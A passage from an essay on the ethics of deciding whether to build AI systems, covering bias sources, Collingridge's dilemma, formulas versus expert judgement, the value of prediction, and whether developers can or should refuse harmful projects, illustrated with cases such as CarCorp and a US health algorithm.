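| Representation bias | Data | The data has too few of some of the people or things the system will meet | About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a popular image dataset, come from the United States and 1% from China |
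| Measurement bias | Problem formulation and data | A proxy is too crude, or is less accurate for some groups | Arrests stand for crime, though police watch some communities more closely |
| Aggregation bias | Training | One model covers groups that need different ones | A general language tool mistakes a local rapper's lyrics for threats when young people in Chicago tweet them |
| Learning bias | Training | The goal set for training widens gaps in performance | A method that protects privacy makes a model less accurate for groups with little data |
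| Evaluation bias | Evaluation | The test data does not resemble the people the system will meet | Dark-skinned women made up 7.4% and 4.4% of two sets of test faces, so the tests missed high error rates for them |
| Deployment bias | Deployment and use | People use the system differently from how its designers intended | Courts use tools that predict reoffending to help decide the length of a sentence |

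The list is useful because it matches remedies to causes. Suresh and Guttag describe the life cycle as a chain of mathematical functions, with separate steps for drawing a sample, turning concepts into measurements, fitting a model and acting on its output. Representation bias comes from the sampling step, so better sampling can fix it. Measurement bias arises when a concept is turned into a proxy, so a larger sample measured the same way will still be biased.

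Outsiders can find a remedy once a system is in use. Black and colleagues describe the case of Upstart, a lender that agreed in 2020 to have a civil rights law firm examine its lending model for racial discrimination. The firm found a legally relevant difference between the rates at which the model selected Black and white applicants. It then tested versions of the model that used different combinations of facts about each applicant, and found one that discriminated less, with a loss of performance the firm considered acceptable. However, Upstart had already updated its model by the time the firm finished.

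None of the seven sources is the decision to build. The chain of functions starts from the concepts a team wants to capture, and by then somebody has already picked a problem and chosen to model it. Historical bias comes closest to a purpose harm, because it can make even an accurate model harmful, but it concerns patterns in the data. The invented city's tool would harm the residents it scares away from applying even if it had none of the seven faults. Suresh and Guttag do say that understanding which remedies are feasible can help people decide when not to deploy a system. They don't estimate how much harm each source causes, so we can't tell from their list whether most harm begins in the stages it covers.

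### Collingridge's dilemma

The best theoretical argument for waiting comes from David Collingridge, a British historian of science. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he pointed out that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know about them and can still change the technology. Change is easy early on, when nobody can see why it is needed, but it has become slow and expensive by the time the need is obvious. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the early ignorance to the fact that a young technology is still changing, and that its effects appear only as people turn it into products and use them widely.

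A review at the decision to build therefore happens when reviewers know least. They may reject a useful system because of harms that would never have happened, or approve one that causes harm nobody foresaw.

Purpose harms are a partial exception, because people can often work them out from the aim. Amsterdam's Participation Council needed no test results to object to the city's welfare tool on grounds of fundamental rights. But it is harder to predict how large a harm will be than whether it will happen. Officials in the invented city could guess that some eligible residents would be put off, without knowing whether to expect 20 or 2,000. The difference matters if the tool would also free caseworkers to pay other people sooner. Foresight is enough when an objection rests on principle or the task is plainly impossible. When people have to weigh harms against benefits, it often gives them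 only a rough estimate of the harms and no estimate of the benefits.

Collingridge was also writing about whole technologies, whereas a single project rarely starts from complete ignorance. The dilemma is much worse for the first organisation to try something than for later ones. A hospital considering Epic's sepsis tool in 2022, for example, could read the outside test published in 2021.

Collingridge did not think the problem insurmountable and, according to *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), favoured governance that acts early and adapts to new evidence. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) suggests keeping regulation flexible or trying to predict a technology's possible futures as early as possible. For a single project, a small pilot is a sensible compromise because it produces evidence while the system is still easy to stop. But the people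 in the pilot bear the risk, and a pilot works only if harm stays contained. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) warns that when risks cascade through a complex system, an intervention that waits for fuller information may no longer work. This is a serious worry for a stock-trading tool that many firms share, but much less so for a welfare tool in one city.

### When risks occur

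Counts of AI risks seem to favour later action. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri et al., 2024) collects risks from published frameworks and sorts them by cause, including whether they occur before or after deployment. Of the 1,725 risks in its March 2026 version, drawn from 74 documents, it places 62% after deployment and 13% before. The other 25% span both periods or have no clear time. Among reported incidents, the share before deployment is smaller still, at 2% in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *incident overview*, which classifies reports from the public AI Incident Database.

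These figures classify risks by when they occur, not by which decision caused them. The cleaner in the invented city fell into arrears after deployment because of a target variable that the team had chosen long before. If a company built the mulching machine from Keyes and colleagues' satire, every death would count as post-deployment. So would nearly any purpose harm, since a system can hardly achieve its purpose before anyone uses it. Incident reports are also bound to lean towards use because people usually report a system after it has affected someone.

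The repository also does not measure how much harm occurs. It lists risks that people have described, but does not record how likely or severe they are. Slattery and colleagues say the right balance of attention would depend on that evidence, and warn that focusing too much on risks after deployment may hide threats from development itself.

More reliable labels would not show which decisions caused the harms. Language models classify the incidents, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compares eight models with two human reviewers on ten incidents. On the questions about cause, which include timing, every model matched the reviewers' agreed answers more often than the reviewers had at first matched each other. The update describes these questions as covering the stage that a harm "stems from", but the repository defines timing only as when the risk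 occurs. The counts will support neither side until someone traces a large sample of incidents back to the decisions that caused them.

### The cost of not building

Rejecting a system leaves current practice and its mistakes in place. If the invented city rejects its fraud tool, caseworkers will still decide whom to investigate, and some will suspect the wrong people. Reviewers who list only the harms of building a system treat current practice as harmless.

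Members of the public seem to take seriously what might be lost by not developing an AI use. In *Particip-AI*, Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) asked 295 people to suggest uses for AI, imagine the effects of developing and of not developing them, and say whether each should go ahead. The effects participants expected from not developing a use significantly influenced their verdicts. Their answers also raised the concern that people turn to technology when a problem needs something else. Because the participants were imagining the future, the study is better evidence of what reviewers should ask than of how much anyone would lose if a use were not developed.

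Delay can do harm too, even when the aim is a better system. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe, 2025) models an agency that wants to help people before something bad happens to them, such as eviction. Each month the agency learns more about every household, so its predictions about individuals improve. But the households at greatest risk are the first to lose their homes. If 50 households each have a 40% chance of eviction every month, only about 11 will still be housed after three months. The households that remain in the wider population are more alike and harder to rank, so the agency can become worse at choosing whom to help even as its predictions improve. In the model, helping earlier works better when risks are very unequal or the budget is large.

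This is an argument against waiting for perfect data, but it does not always favour building an AI system. An agency could act early using a crude checklist, and a long software project might itself cause delay.

### Statistical and clinical judgement

Psychologists have argued since the mid-twentieth century about whether experts or formulas make better predictions. In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Recht (2025) returns to Paul Meehl, the American psychologist who set out the issue in a 1954 book. Meehl compared *clinical judgement*, in which an expert weighs a case informally, with *statistical prediction*, which applies a rule based on how often things happened in the past. He limited the comparison to questions with a few possible answers, such as whether a prisoner will break parole, and gave the expert and the rule the same information. He concluded that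 statistical prediction would never do worse than clinical judgement under these conditions.

His earliest example dates from the 1920s, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied parole in Illinois. Burgess listed 21 factors, such as whether a man had held a job before, and gave each man one point for every favourable factor. He then compared a rule that required at least ten points with two prison psychiatrists' opinions of 1,000 men.

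| Forecaster | Correct when predicting success | Correct when predicting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's rule | 86% | 51% |

The rule was only one percentage point ahead of the first psychiatrist at predicting success, and it tied with the second at predicting violations. But it made a prediction for every prisoner, while the psychiatrists could say they were uncertain. Later reviews found a similar pattern across many subjects. In 2000, Grove and colleagues compared formulas with experts on 136 predictions. Formulas were ahead by about five percentage points or more in 46% of them, the two methods were close in 48%, and experts were clearly ahead in fewer than 6%. In 2006, Ægisdóttir and colleagues found that statistical methods did better in 52% of 48 comparisons and experts did better in 10%. An organisation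 would therefore be unwise to expect experts to do better than a formula, although they sometimes do.

Recht argues that the way researchers score forecasts makes this result almost inevitable. Suppose that 100 benefit claims look identical on paper and 20 of them contain errors. A forecaster gives each claim a probability *p* of containing an error. The score is the average squared difference between *p* and the outcome, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.2 scores (20 × 0.8² + 80 × 0.2²) / 100 = 0.16. A more suspicious caseworker who forecasts 0.4 scores 0.20, and every other forecast also scores worse than 0.16. If the future resembles the past, the best forecast is therefore the past rate among similar cases. Other scoring methods may favor a different forecast, but it still depends only on that rate.

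An expert can beat the formula by noticing something missing from the data. Meehl's example is a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken his leg. Meehl accepted that clinicians notice such things, but said someone should count how often they are right when they claim an exception.

This evidence counts strongly against the assumption that people decide better than machines, but it is a weaker argument for building AI. Burgess needed only paper and addition, so an office could gain much of the benefit from a checklist. Recht also lists drawbacks that the averages leave out. Rules become outdated as populations change, and staff who defer to them lose expertise. Doctors and judges often consider benefits that aren't recorded in any data, and a person facing a decision cares more about their own case than about the average. A local test may also contradict the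 general pattern, as when Amsterdam found that its tool was no better than its caseworkers.

### Better prediction or more help

Even if a model predicts better than staff, the money might achieve more elsewhere. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, offer a way to calculate this for agencies that want to find the people in greatest need. Such an agency can improve its predictions or pay staff to screen more people. The calculation uses four quantities:

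- β is the share of the population that counts as worst-off.
- α is the share that the agency can screen.
- R² is the share of the variation in people's outcomes that the predictions explain, from 0 for useless to 1 for perfect.
- V is the share of the worst-off whom the agency finds.

The agency ranks everyone by predicted outcome and screens the worst α. If outcomes and prediction errors follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, then

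V = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(α), Φ⁻¹(β); √R²) / β

Here Φ⁻¹ turns a share of the population into a cut-off on the bell curve. Φ₂ is the probability that a person's predicted and actual outcomes both fall below their cut-offs when the correlation between the two outcomes is √R².

A hypothetical employment office has 1,000 clients and enough staff to interview 200 of them. It wants to find the 200 who will be out of work longest. If its model has an R² of 0.25, the office will find 87 of them, according to the formula. With 100 more interviews it would find 115, a gain of 28. If it raised R² by 0.10 instead, it would find 98, a gain of 11. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues call the first gain divided by the second the *prediction-access ratio*, which here is about 2.5. The office should pay for more interviews if they cost less than 2.5 times as much as the better model, and otherwise improve the model. If the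 extra interviews and the better model each cost €20,000, it should pay for the interviews, but if the model costs only €5,000, it should improve the model.

The ratio changes with the starting point. Small improvements in prediction are most valuable when existing predictions are almost useless, or when they are almost perfect and the agency can screen exactly as many people as are in need. Between those extremes, where most programmes operate, increasing capacity usually finds more people in need than an equal improvement in prediction.

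Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues checked the theory on German administrative records covering 274,515 jobseekers and 553,980 periods of unemployment. They trained a model on periods that began in 2010 and 2011 and tested it on periods that began in 2015. It explained 15% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, which is typical for predictions about people's lives. About 15% of cases lasted more than a year, the German definition of long-term unemployment. An agency would find 28% of these cases by screening a tenth of jobseekers, 56% by screening a quarter, and three-quarters by screening about 40%. Here too, more screening capacity generally helped more than an equal rise in R², although the researchers simulated the better predictions by shrinking the model's errors.

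A decision tree with four levels of questions, small enough to print on one sheet of paper, did nearly as well. It lost between 1% and 8% of the value, depending on how many people the agency could screen. An office could use the tree and spend the savings on interviews.

The same formula can help with the decision to build, which depends partly on the practice the model would replace. Suppose the office with 1,000 clients has no model and picks 200 people for interview at random, which would find 40 of the 200 it wants. A model as good as the German one would find 75. Random selection would need about 175 extra interviews to match that, so a model that costs as much as 100 interviews is worth building. Now suppose the office already has a checklist that explains 10% of the variation. The checklist would find 68, and about 27 extra interviews would match the model, so the same model at the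 same price is not worth building.

But the calculation measures only how many people an agency finds, not whether the help works. It also assumes that screening someone who is not in need does them no harm, which is reasonable for an offer of job training but not for a fraud investigation. In the invented city, more capacity could mean more wrongful investigations, and the formula would leave out the harm they do. The formula would be a much better guide to a tool for finding people who miss out on benefits, like the one Hans de Zwart suggested to Amsterdam.

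## The objection that developers do not make the decision

Calls for developers to refuse harmful projects assume that developers can stop them. Many developers reply that they cannot, for four reasons:

- Engineers lack the authority to stop a project.
- People who make components cannot see how anyone will use the finished system.
- A client or manager has already decided by the time the work reaches them.
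- If one team refuses, another will build the system.

"Developer" can mean a salaried programmer or the company that employs her, and the objection is much more convincing when applied to the programmer. She may be unable to stop a project that her company could turn down.

### What engineers can stop

For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they worked on, and what they did about them. They received 115 survey responses in the summer of 2022 and interviewed 21 of the respondents. The most common concerns were about military uses, privacy, advertising and surveillance.

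Engineers found it easiest to resolve a concern when it did not threaten what the employer or client wanted. One engineer reported a fault in software that simulated construction cranes. His company, nervous after several serious crane accidents, investigated and traced the fault to a data entry error. On another project, the same engineer objected to rounding down the map coordinates of properties because this would wrongly deny some people insurance. He suggested adding a "maybe" result for properties near a boundary. The client told him she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit. An engineer at a payday lender felt unable to raise his concern because it amounted to asking the founders to close the company.

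The evidence supports the objection for purpose harms, where it matters most. An engineer who objects to such a harm is questioning the product or the whole business, and Widder and colleagues found that engineers with concerns of this kind saw few options except to leave.

Leaving a job is hard for many of them. Respondents mentioned debts, dependants and medical conditions. One interviewee described Indian engineers on H-1B visas, which tie a foreign worker's right to stay in the United States to a job. Engineers who leave a job have to find new work quickly or leave the country. After another interviewee raised a concern, a director in the aid sector told him that his career there was "pretty much over". Hostile managers discouraged people from speaking up, and so did friendly ones, because employees did not want to upset them.

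Some engineers did change a project. One told his manager that he would not release a rushed update to hospital software because it could endanger patients, and management reconsidered whether the update was necessary. A researcher steered his team away from software that identifies people by their faces and towards software that checks whether two pictures show the same person. He had ethical reasons, but he persuaded his managers by saying that the team was too small for the harder task. Widder and colleagues recruited people who already had concerns, so their study shows how engineers succeed or fail, but not how often.

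*Who Speaks for Ethics?* (Olson, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) gives rough numbers from a survey of 217 software practitioners in several parts of the world. Of the 181 who answered the question, 38% said their employer had asked them to contribute to software they considered unethical. Among respondents who saw ethical issues in their employer's software, 25% said they could rarely or never intervene. Similarly, 27% said that raising an issue with senior colleagues rarely or never influenced the final product. Most therefore reported some influence. But the survey covered every kind of ethical issue, including poor support for screen readers, and an engineer who can fix that may still be unable to stop a project.

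Engineers may also have power that they choose not to use. For *A New Digital Divide?*, Miklian and Hoelscher (2025) surveyed 421 developers in Silicon Valley and the wider Bay Area in mid-2024. Over half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Miklian and Hoelscher also asked what developers would do if pressured to restrict people's freedoms, for example by creating a security feature that could help someone spy on citizens. Of those surveyed, 74% said they would still build it, and 26% said they would refuse or raise it with someone more senior.

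Miklian and Hoelscher suggest that those who would comply may fear for their jobs, feel a duty to their employer, or believe that someone else would do the work. Of these reasons, only fear for their jobs clearly suggests a lack of power. Over half of the social media employees said they would build the feature "without significant objection", which sounds more like willingness than a lack of power. The sample was not random and the case was hypothetical, so the figures are a poor guide to how many developers would comply in practice.

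An engineer's power to refuse also depends on the job market. One engineer whom Widder and colleagues interviewed recalled that every developer he knew still had work after the 2008 financial crash, and thought this gave developers a duty to be stubborn about ethics. More recently, Andrew Duca, founder of the tax software company Awaken Tax, told IT Brew that developers worry about whether they could find another job.

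Within a project, however, engineers sometimes have more power than anyone meant to give them. Dankloff and colleagues cite earlier research on automated public decisions in which discretion shifted from regulators to developers, who often became the main decision-makers. A programmer in the invented city cannot call off the search for false claims, but she may be the one who decides that a corrected claim counts as false. She is still responsible for choosing the target variable carefully, even though she has no authority over whether the system is built.

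*Shaping AI from within* (Selling and Strimling, 2026) reviews research on AI developers' power and values, and describes it as limited and often contradictory. That research suggests that individual engineers can often improve a system but can seldom stop one.

### Components and their final use

Software teams usually divide a large system into *modules*, parts that people can build and repair without knowing the details of the rest. A system that detects intruders at a power plant might begin as academic research, which other programmers turn into a free model that anyone can download. A specialist firm adapts the model to the plant's cameras, and the researcher may never hear of the plant.

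For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open source projects to find out how this way of working affects their sense of responsibility. The engineers generally acknowledged that AI could do harm, but thought dealing with it was somebody else's job. An academic who had developed a general method for improving models saw no risk in it beyond the ways people could already abuse machine learning. An engineer who had assembled a translation demo from existing parts expected the next engineer to know about bias, and placed the final responsibility on the client who deployed the service.

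People closer to the users also passed responsibility on. A technical lead at a company that made virtual reality software for defence customers was relieved that programme managers dealt with those customers. He said this let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects" of the work.

Some of this ignorance comes from how companies organise the work. They keep engineers away from customers to let them concentrate on code, and they try to grow to a size at which nobody could know every customer. One participant knew and trusted his current clients, but expected to lose track once his product had thousands. Dividing the work also affects which harms engineers notice. A researcher on a military project wanted more discussion of bias inside cyber weapons, but was less concerned about how his customers chose their targets.

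Component makers can still learn a lot about how people use their work. The virtual reality company vetted its customers before selling to them. Another company offered a version of its software only to people who registered with an email address, so it knew who they were. A third cancelled a contract after news reports that the customer was using its software unethically. Managers took most of these steps, so the examples are better evidence of what companies can do than of what individual engineers can do.

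*Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (2024) argues that people who develop or supply AI bear some moral responsibility for any use they could reasonably foresee, even one they did not want. Someone who throws a rock at another person's head cannot escape blame by refusing to think about where it will land. A civilian developer therefore bears some responsibility if an army uses its system in a conflict, though it may meet this responsibility by taking steps to make such use less likely.

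*Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) answers the related excuse "I am just an engineer", which treats tools as neutral and holds users responsible for their effects. Many US cities once turned to traffic engineers as impartial experts. The engineers assumed that faster traffic was good for everyone. Their designs helped shape decades of building around the car, and had much the same effect as a law giving the streets to drivers.

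These replies work well for a component with a few likely uses, such as software that recognises faces in a crowd, but less well for a method that improves almost any model. The maker of such a method can foresee that somebody will misuse it, but so can the maker of a programming language, and refusing to build the method would prevent the good uses along with the bad ones. For such components, the better place to prevent harm is the decision to sell to a particular customer or to adapt the component to a particular task, because by then somebody knows the purpose and can still refuse.

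### Clients and managers who have already decided

An engineer often joins a project after someone else has agreed to it, particularly at companies that build software to order. One consultant told Widder and colleagues that pleasing the client affects future contracts, so an engineer who dislikes a request has to put up with it. Inside technology companies, senior leaders often make the important choices. In Miklian and Hoelscher's survey, 81% of developers said that their chief executive's or founder's personal beliefs influenced product design "a great deal" or "a fair amount".

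This objection excuses the company less than the engineer. A client can decide that it wants a system, but a company still has to agree to build it. For ready-made products, the company decides before it has any client. Epic, for example, built its sepsis tool before hospitals adopted it. A vendor that builds a product and then persuades a city to buy it cannot say the city decided first.

Public officials feel constrained too. For *Studying Up Public Sector AI*, Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people who could make decisions about AI in public agencies. Their choices depended on agency leaders, frontline workers, the legal system and the companies they hired. Legal, social and practical obstacles discouraged them from involving a wider range of people, such as the communities a system would affect. A programmer can therefore blame her managers, the managers can blame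 the agency, and the agency's officials can blame the law or the limited choice of products.

Philosophers call it the *problem of many hands* when so many people contribute to a harm that it is difficult to hold any one of them responsible, and everybody has an excuse. *Excuses, excuses* (2025) examines the excuses available to AI developers, who are central to the business of AI but whom the industry treats as marginal in moral matters. It calls this arrangement morally unjustifiable. It also finds evidence that developers feel responsible for more than their job descriptions cover, but lack a professional community that could examine their choices.

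Each person who shares responsibility for a decision still bears some of it. If the invented city's welfare director, the vendor's chief executive and the lead programmer all know that a tool will frighten eligible people away from benefits, each has a reason to object, but their duties differ because they have different amounts of power. The director can cancel the project, and the chief executive can decline the contract. The programmer can warn both of them and refuse to work on it, but whether her refusal achieves anything depends on how easily they can replace her.

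### "Someone else will build it"

Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who teaches ethics to mathematics students at Cambridge, replies in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) that someone else *might* do the work, but might not. A replacement may be hard to find, slow to hire or less skilled. Refusal can therefore stop a project, delay it or make it more expensive, even when the employer is determined to continue.

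A simple calculation shows when refusal reduces harm. Suppose that a system will run until a fixed date, *T* years away, and do *h* units of harm each year if the programmer stays. If she refuses, there is a probability *q* that somebody replaces her after a delay of *d* years, and the system then does *k* units of harm a year. Refusal reduces the expected harm if

*q* × (*T* − *d*) × *k* < *T* × *h*

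In the invented city, a programmer thinks the fraud tool will wrongly delay 60 payments a year for five years, or 300 in total. She expects that if she refuses to build it, there is an 80% chance that the city will replace her after six months and a 20% chance that it will give up. If her replacement builds an equally harmful tool, the expected number of delayed payments is 0.8 × 4.5 × 60 = 216, so her refusal prevents 84 in expectation. But if her replacement is careless and the tool delays 90 payments a year, the expected number is 0.8 × 4.5 × 90 = 324. She would then prevent more harm by staying, as long as she could keep the tool to 60 a year.

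People who want to keep a well-paid job have a motive to overestimate *q* and the carelessness of their replacement. They may also overestimate how much they can improve a project from the inside. The engineer with the insurance software had a practical remedy, but the client rejected it.

In the cases that Widder and colleagues collected, some developers, but not all, seemed able to stop a project by refusing to work on it. One contractor heard that the client had cancelled his project after he resigned, and thought that his departure had made the consulting firm look incapable of managing it. Another interviewee was the only person on his team with serious software skills, and doubted that the team could deploy the system without him. But when one survey respondent turned down a contract, the company hired someone else. He came to think it would have been more ethical to take the contract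 and do a bad job. That would be risky, because a company may deploy a bad system anyway, and the people it affects would suffer from its faults.

Refusal is most likely to change the outcome when a project is already struggling or when few people have the necessary skills. It is less likely to matter when the skills are common and the company is committed. The software company Palantir continued its contract for US immigration enforcement, although its chief executive, Alex Karp, said that some of his favourite employees had left over the work.

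*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) argues that it matters who takes part, even if refusal would make no difference to the harm. People have reasons of integrity not to build something they cannot endorse, even if others will, and a comparison of outcomes leaves those reasons out. The argument draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams, who imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons but is offered a job at a laboratory that develops them. If George declines, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research more eagerly. Williams thought that a moral theory on which George should simply accept ignores his relationship to his own deepest commitments.

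Integrity gives George a good reason to decline, but it does not protect the people the weapons might kill. An engineer in his position should be clear whether she is refusing in order to prevent a harm or to stay out of it. If she wants to prevent it, she may need to do more than resign, such as warn the client or persuade her colleagues to refuse with her.

Claiming that someone else will build a system can also help make it true. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* points out that a company that builds an effective version of a dubious system makes it easier for others to follow and puts those that hold back at a competitive disadvantage. If ten companies each build a system because they expect the other nine to, all ten can say that refusing would have changed nothing. The paper therefore treats the decision not to build as a collective question as well as an individual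 one.

### Collective refusal and professional bans

The number of people who refuse matters because an employer needs only one willing replacement. Suppose a company can approach ten qualified engineers, each with a 30% chance of accepting the work, independently of the others. The chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. If a professional rule reduced each engineer's chance of accepting to 5%, the chance that at least one accepts would fall to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A single refusal barely affects the company's chances, but a norm that most of the profession follows could stop the project.

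The best-known attempt at collective refusal in AI concerned Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's involvement, and some resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. It also published AI principles that included a pledge not to design AI for weapons.

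The protest changed what Google did, which scattered resignations probably would not have achieved. But the Pentagon continued Project Maven with other contractors, including Palantir. In February 2025 Google removed from its principles the weapons pledge the employees had won, which it was free to do because the pledge was company policy.

Many engineers are in a weaker position than Google's employees were, and an engineer who is the only person in the office with a concern has no group to join. Most of the people Widder and colleagues interviewed were contractors, sold software to other businesses or worked outside the technology industry. Few mentioned unions, and one who had tried to organise a union had done so alone.

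A profession can forbid its members to do certain work for any employer. In 2020 the American Institute of Architects barred its members from knowingly designing spaces intended for execution or torture, including prolonged solitary confinement. A member who is offered such a commission can now cite a shared rule instead of a personal objection. But the institute's most severe penalty is expulsion, and architects can practise without belonging to it, so a state that wants an execution chamber can look for an architect who is not a member.

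Software developers would find such a ban harder to enforce. Most need no licence, and Miklian and Hoelscher say the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics, the best known in computing, is weakly enforced. The scope of a ban would also be harder to define. An execution chamber has one purpose, obvious from the plans, whereas a program that ranks people by risk could be used to find fraud suspects or people who need help. A ban is best suited to a purpose that most of the profession rejects and that an engineer can recognise before starting work. A system for selecting people to torture would qualify, but Amsterdam's welfare tool would not, because reasonable people disagreed about it.

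### Giving the duty to people with authority

If engineers can seldom stop a project, it makes more sense to give the main duty to the people who can. Executives decide which products a company develops and which contracts it accepts. Clients and public buyers decide what to order, and purchasing rules can require them to justify the choice. Miklian and Hoelscher warn that blaming workers for policies set by their leaders can help those leaders avoid responsibility. They propose that companies assess how a feature might affect elections, public debate or privacy, and give that assessment weight when deciding whether to go ahead.

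But people with authority are often the last to learn what is wrong. Widder and Nafus interviewed an engineer whose team had received a request to track garment workers' movements by video. She looked at the footage and saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night. The software would have recorded them as idle whenever they took a break. The client called the project "object tracking", and a manager who read only that description might have seen no problem. The engineer's team quietly gave the work a low priority until the client withdrew.

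This outcome depended on a few engineers stalling, which is an unreliable safeguard. It would be better if the engineer could report what she had seen to someone who had the power to reject the project and was required to answer her. Another participant in the same study learned from an announcement that executives had cancelled two of his team's large contracts on ethical grounds. He agreed with the decision but wished employees had been able to take part in it.

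Executives and clients also have strong reasons to continue. One engineer told Widder and colleagues that almost everyone will do something uncomfortable rather than close a business. His former employer had sold user data to advertisers when it needed money. Giving executives the duty therefore works only if somebody else can hold them to it. Engineers also still have a duty to look into what they are building and report what they find.

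### Whether developers should have a veto

Even where developers could stop a project, they may not be the right people to do so. Nobody elected them. Selling and Strimling also report that AI developers' values and political views differ significantly from those of the wider public. In the Silicon Valley survey, about 78% of respondents were men, and 52% described themselves as left-leaning or liberal, compared with 14% as right-leaning or conservative. If developers could block public projects, they would have influence over policy that other citizens lack.

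Critics who want developers to refuse more work tend to imagine refusals they agree with, but engineers with other views could use the same power. If programmers may block a tool that searches for welfare fraud, they may also block one that finds people who have missed out on benefits, perhaps because they think the government spends too much on welfare. Anyone who defends a veto in the first case has to accept it in the second or explain why the cases differ.

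The right to refuse to take part is much easier to defend. An engineer who declines to work on a fraud tool does not stop the city from hiring someone else, just as a printer who turns down a pamphlet does not ban it. Refusal becomes a veto when the client has no alternative, because one company controls a necessary technology or nearly everyone with the right skills has agreed to refuse. The more effective a collective refusal is, the more its supporters need a justification that people outside the profession could accept.

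Private decisions to build raise the same problem. Nobody elects the executives who launch a product, yet most of the developers whom Miklian and Hoelscher surveyed said that executives' beliefs shape it. When a company develops a commercial product on its own initiative, the public has not decided anything, so an employee who objects is not overruling it. The concern about legitimacy is much stronger when an elected body has openly debated and approved a project.

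Public projects do not always have approval from elected representatives. An engineer who refused to work on Smart Check a year before its pilot would have been opposing a plan by officials, which Amsterdam's elected council had not yet considered. If an engineer or company refused and explained why in public, the decision could go to the council, which would then have to vote on whether to proceed. Developers could delay the project until its supporters had defended it openly, but council members, whom voters can remove, would make the final decision.

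## Whether later changes can repair a badly chosen problem

If a team can fix a badly conceived project by changing its data, its model or the rules for using it, the decision to build matters less than critics say. Many researchers stand between these critics and those who defend later changes. They think harm often enters at problem formulation, when a team turns an acceptable goal into a poor target variable, and that the team should keep the project and change the target.

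Changing what a model predicts can matter. Black and colleagues cite research on models used to choose which taxpayers to audit. A model that predicts how much tax each person has misreported selects very different people from one that predicts whether the amount is above a set limit, though both could truthfully be described as ways to find unpaid tax. Suppose one taxpayer has a 10% chance of owing an extra $50,000, and another has a 90% chance of owing an extra $2,000. A model that predicts amounts ranks the first person higher, because the expected amounts are $5,000 and $1,800. A model that predicts who owes more than $1,000 ranks the second person higher.

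### How teams settle on a target

Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, followed one such choice inside a large US e-commerce and media business, which they call DataVector. One of them worked there as a data scientist for six months in 2017. Their account draws on more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of field notes.

The project they describe belonged to CarCorp, a subsidiary that sells car dealers the details of people who want a loan but have poor credit or a short credit history. The trade calls these people leads. CarCorp's project manager wanted to improve the leads so dealers would keep buying them.

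Staff disagreed about what made a lead good. Some looked at salary, and others at whether the dealer had the car the person wanted. They eventually agreed that a good lead was someone the dealer could finance. Dealers approve loans by different rules, so the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to approve them. CarCorp had processed close to two million leads that year, but dealers had little reason to tell it whom they had approved, and few did. The data scientists said they could not train a model on so little data.

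The team turned to credit scores, which weigh heavily in dealers' decisions. US law prevented CarCorp from getting exact scores from credit bureaus without each person's consent, but it had rough ranges for about a tenth of its leads. Suppliers drew the ranges differently. One might use 476 to 525 and another 451 to 500. Business analysts then suggested that the model predict only whether a person's score was above 500, because according to both market research and trade wisdom, a score above 500 made approval much more likely.

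Too many people scored between 476 and 525, on both sides of the line, and the models sorted them little better than chance. Free tax statistics by postcode did not help. The team considered buying data from Experian, a credit bureau, but the data scientist could not tell whether it would be useful before the company paid for it. Two months later the company halted the project.

Both targets seemed good for business, but CarCorp had too little data on dealers' decisions, so the team settled for the credit score ranges it already had. Nobody explicitly debated the ethics, although the choice would have affected borrowers. Matching would have given most people at least a chance of reaching a dealer, but it would have repeated whatever prejudices dealers already had. The 500 line would have shut out people with lower scores, including some whom dealers might have financed, but it might have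 led dealers to consider people they used to turn away. Passi and Barocas do not think either target was clearly fairer.

This is a problem for relying on a review at the decision to build. Reviewers at that stage would have seen a plan to "improve lead quality", before the line at 500 existed. But the case also shows that a new target may change little. CarCorp wanted to keep its dealers, and neither target reflected whether a loan would be good for the borrower.

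One halted project is little evidence of how other teams work, but Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) found much the same improvisation when they interviewed 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care, for *Measurement as Bricolage*. The interviewees wanted a target that measured the right thing and was also simple, predictable, usable elsewhere and affordable. When a target fell short on one of these criteria, they swapped it for another, combined several outcomes into one, or sometimes gave up on the project. A team that works like this may well drop the more valid target because a model predicts it badly. Guerdan and colleagues knew of only two software tools designed to help teams choose a target.

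### A health algorithm that predicted spending

The best evidence that a new target can repair a system comes from American health care. Many US hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help from nurses and more appointments. Places in these programmes are expensive, so the organisations use algorithms to find the patients likely to benefit most. Such algorithms score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year, according to industry estimates.

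Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the most widely used of these tools at a large academic hospital. They had the algorithm's inputs and scores, as well as records of each patient's later health and costs, a combination outside researchers can seldom get for a commercial product. Their main sample covered 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores for extra care and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

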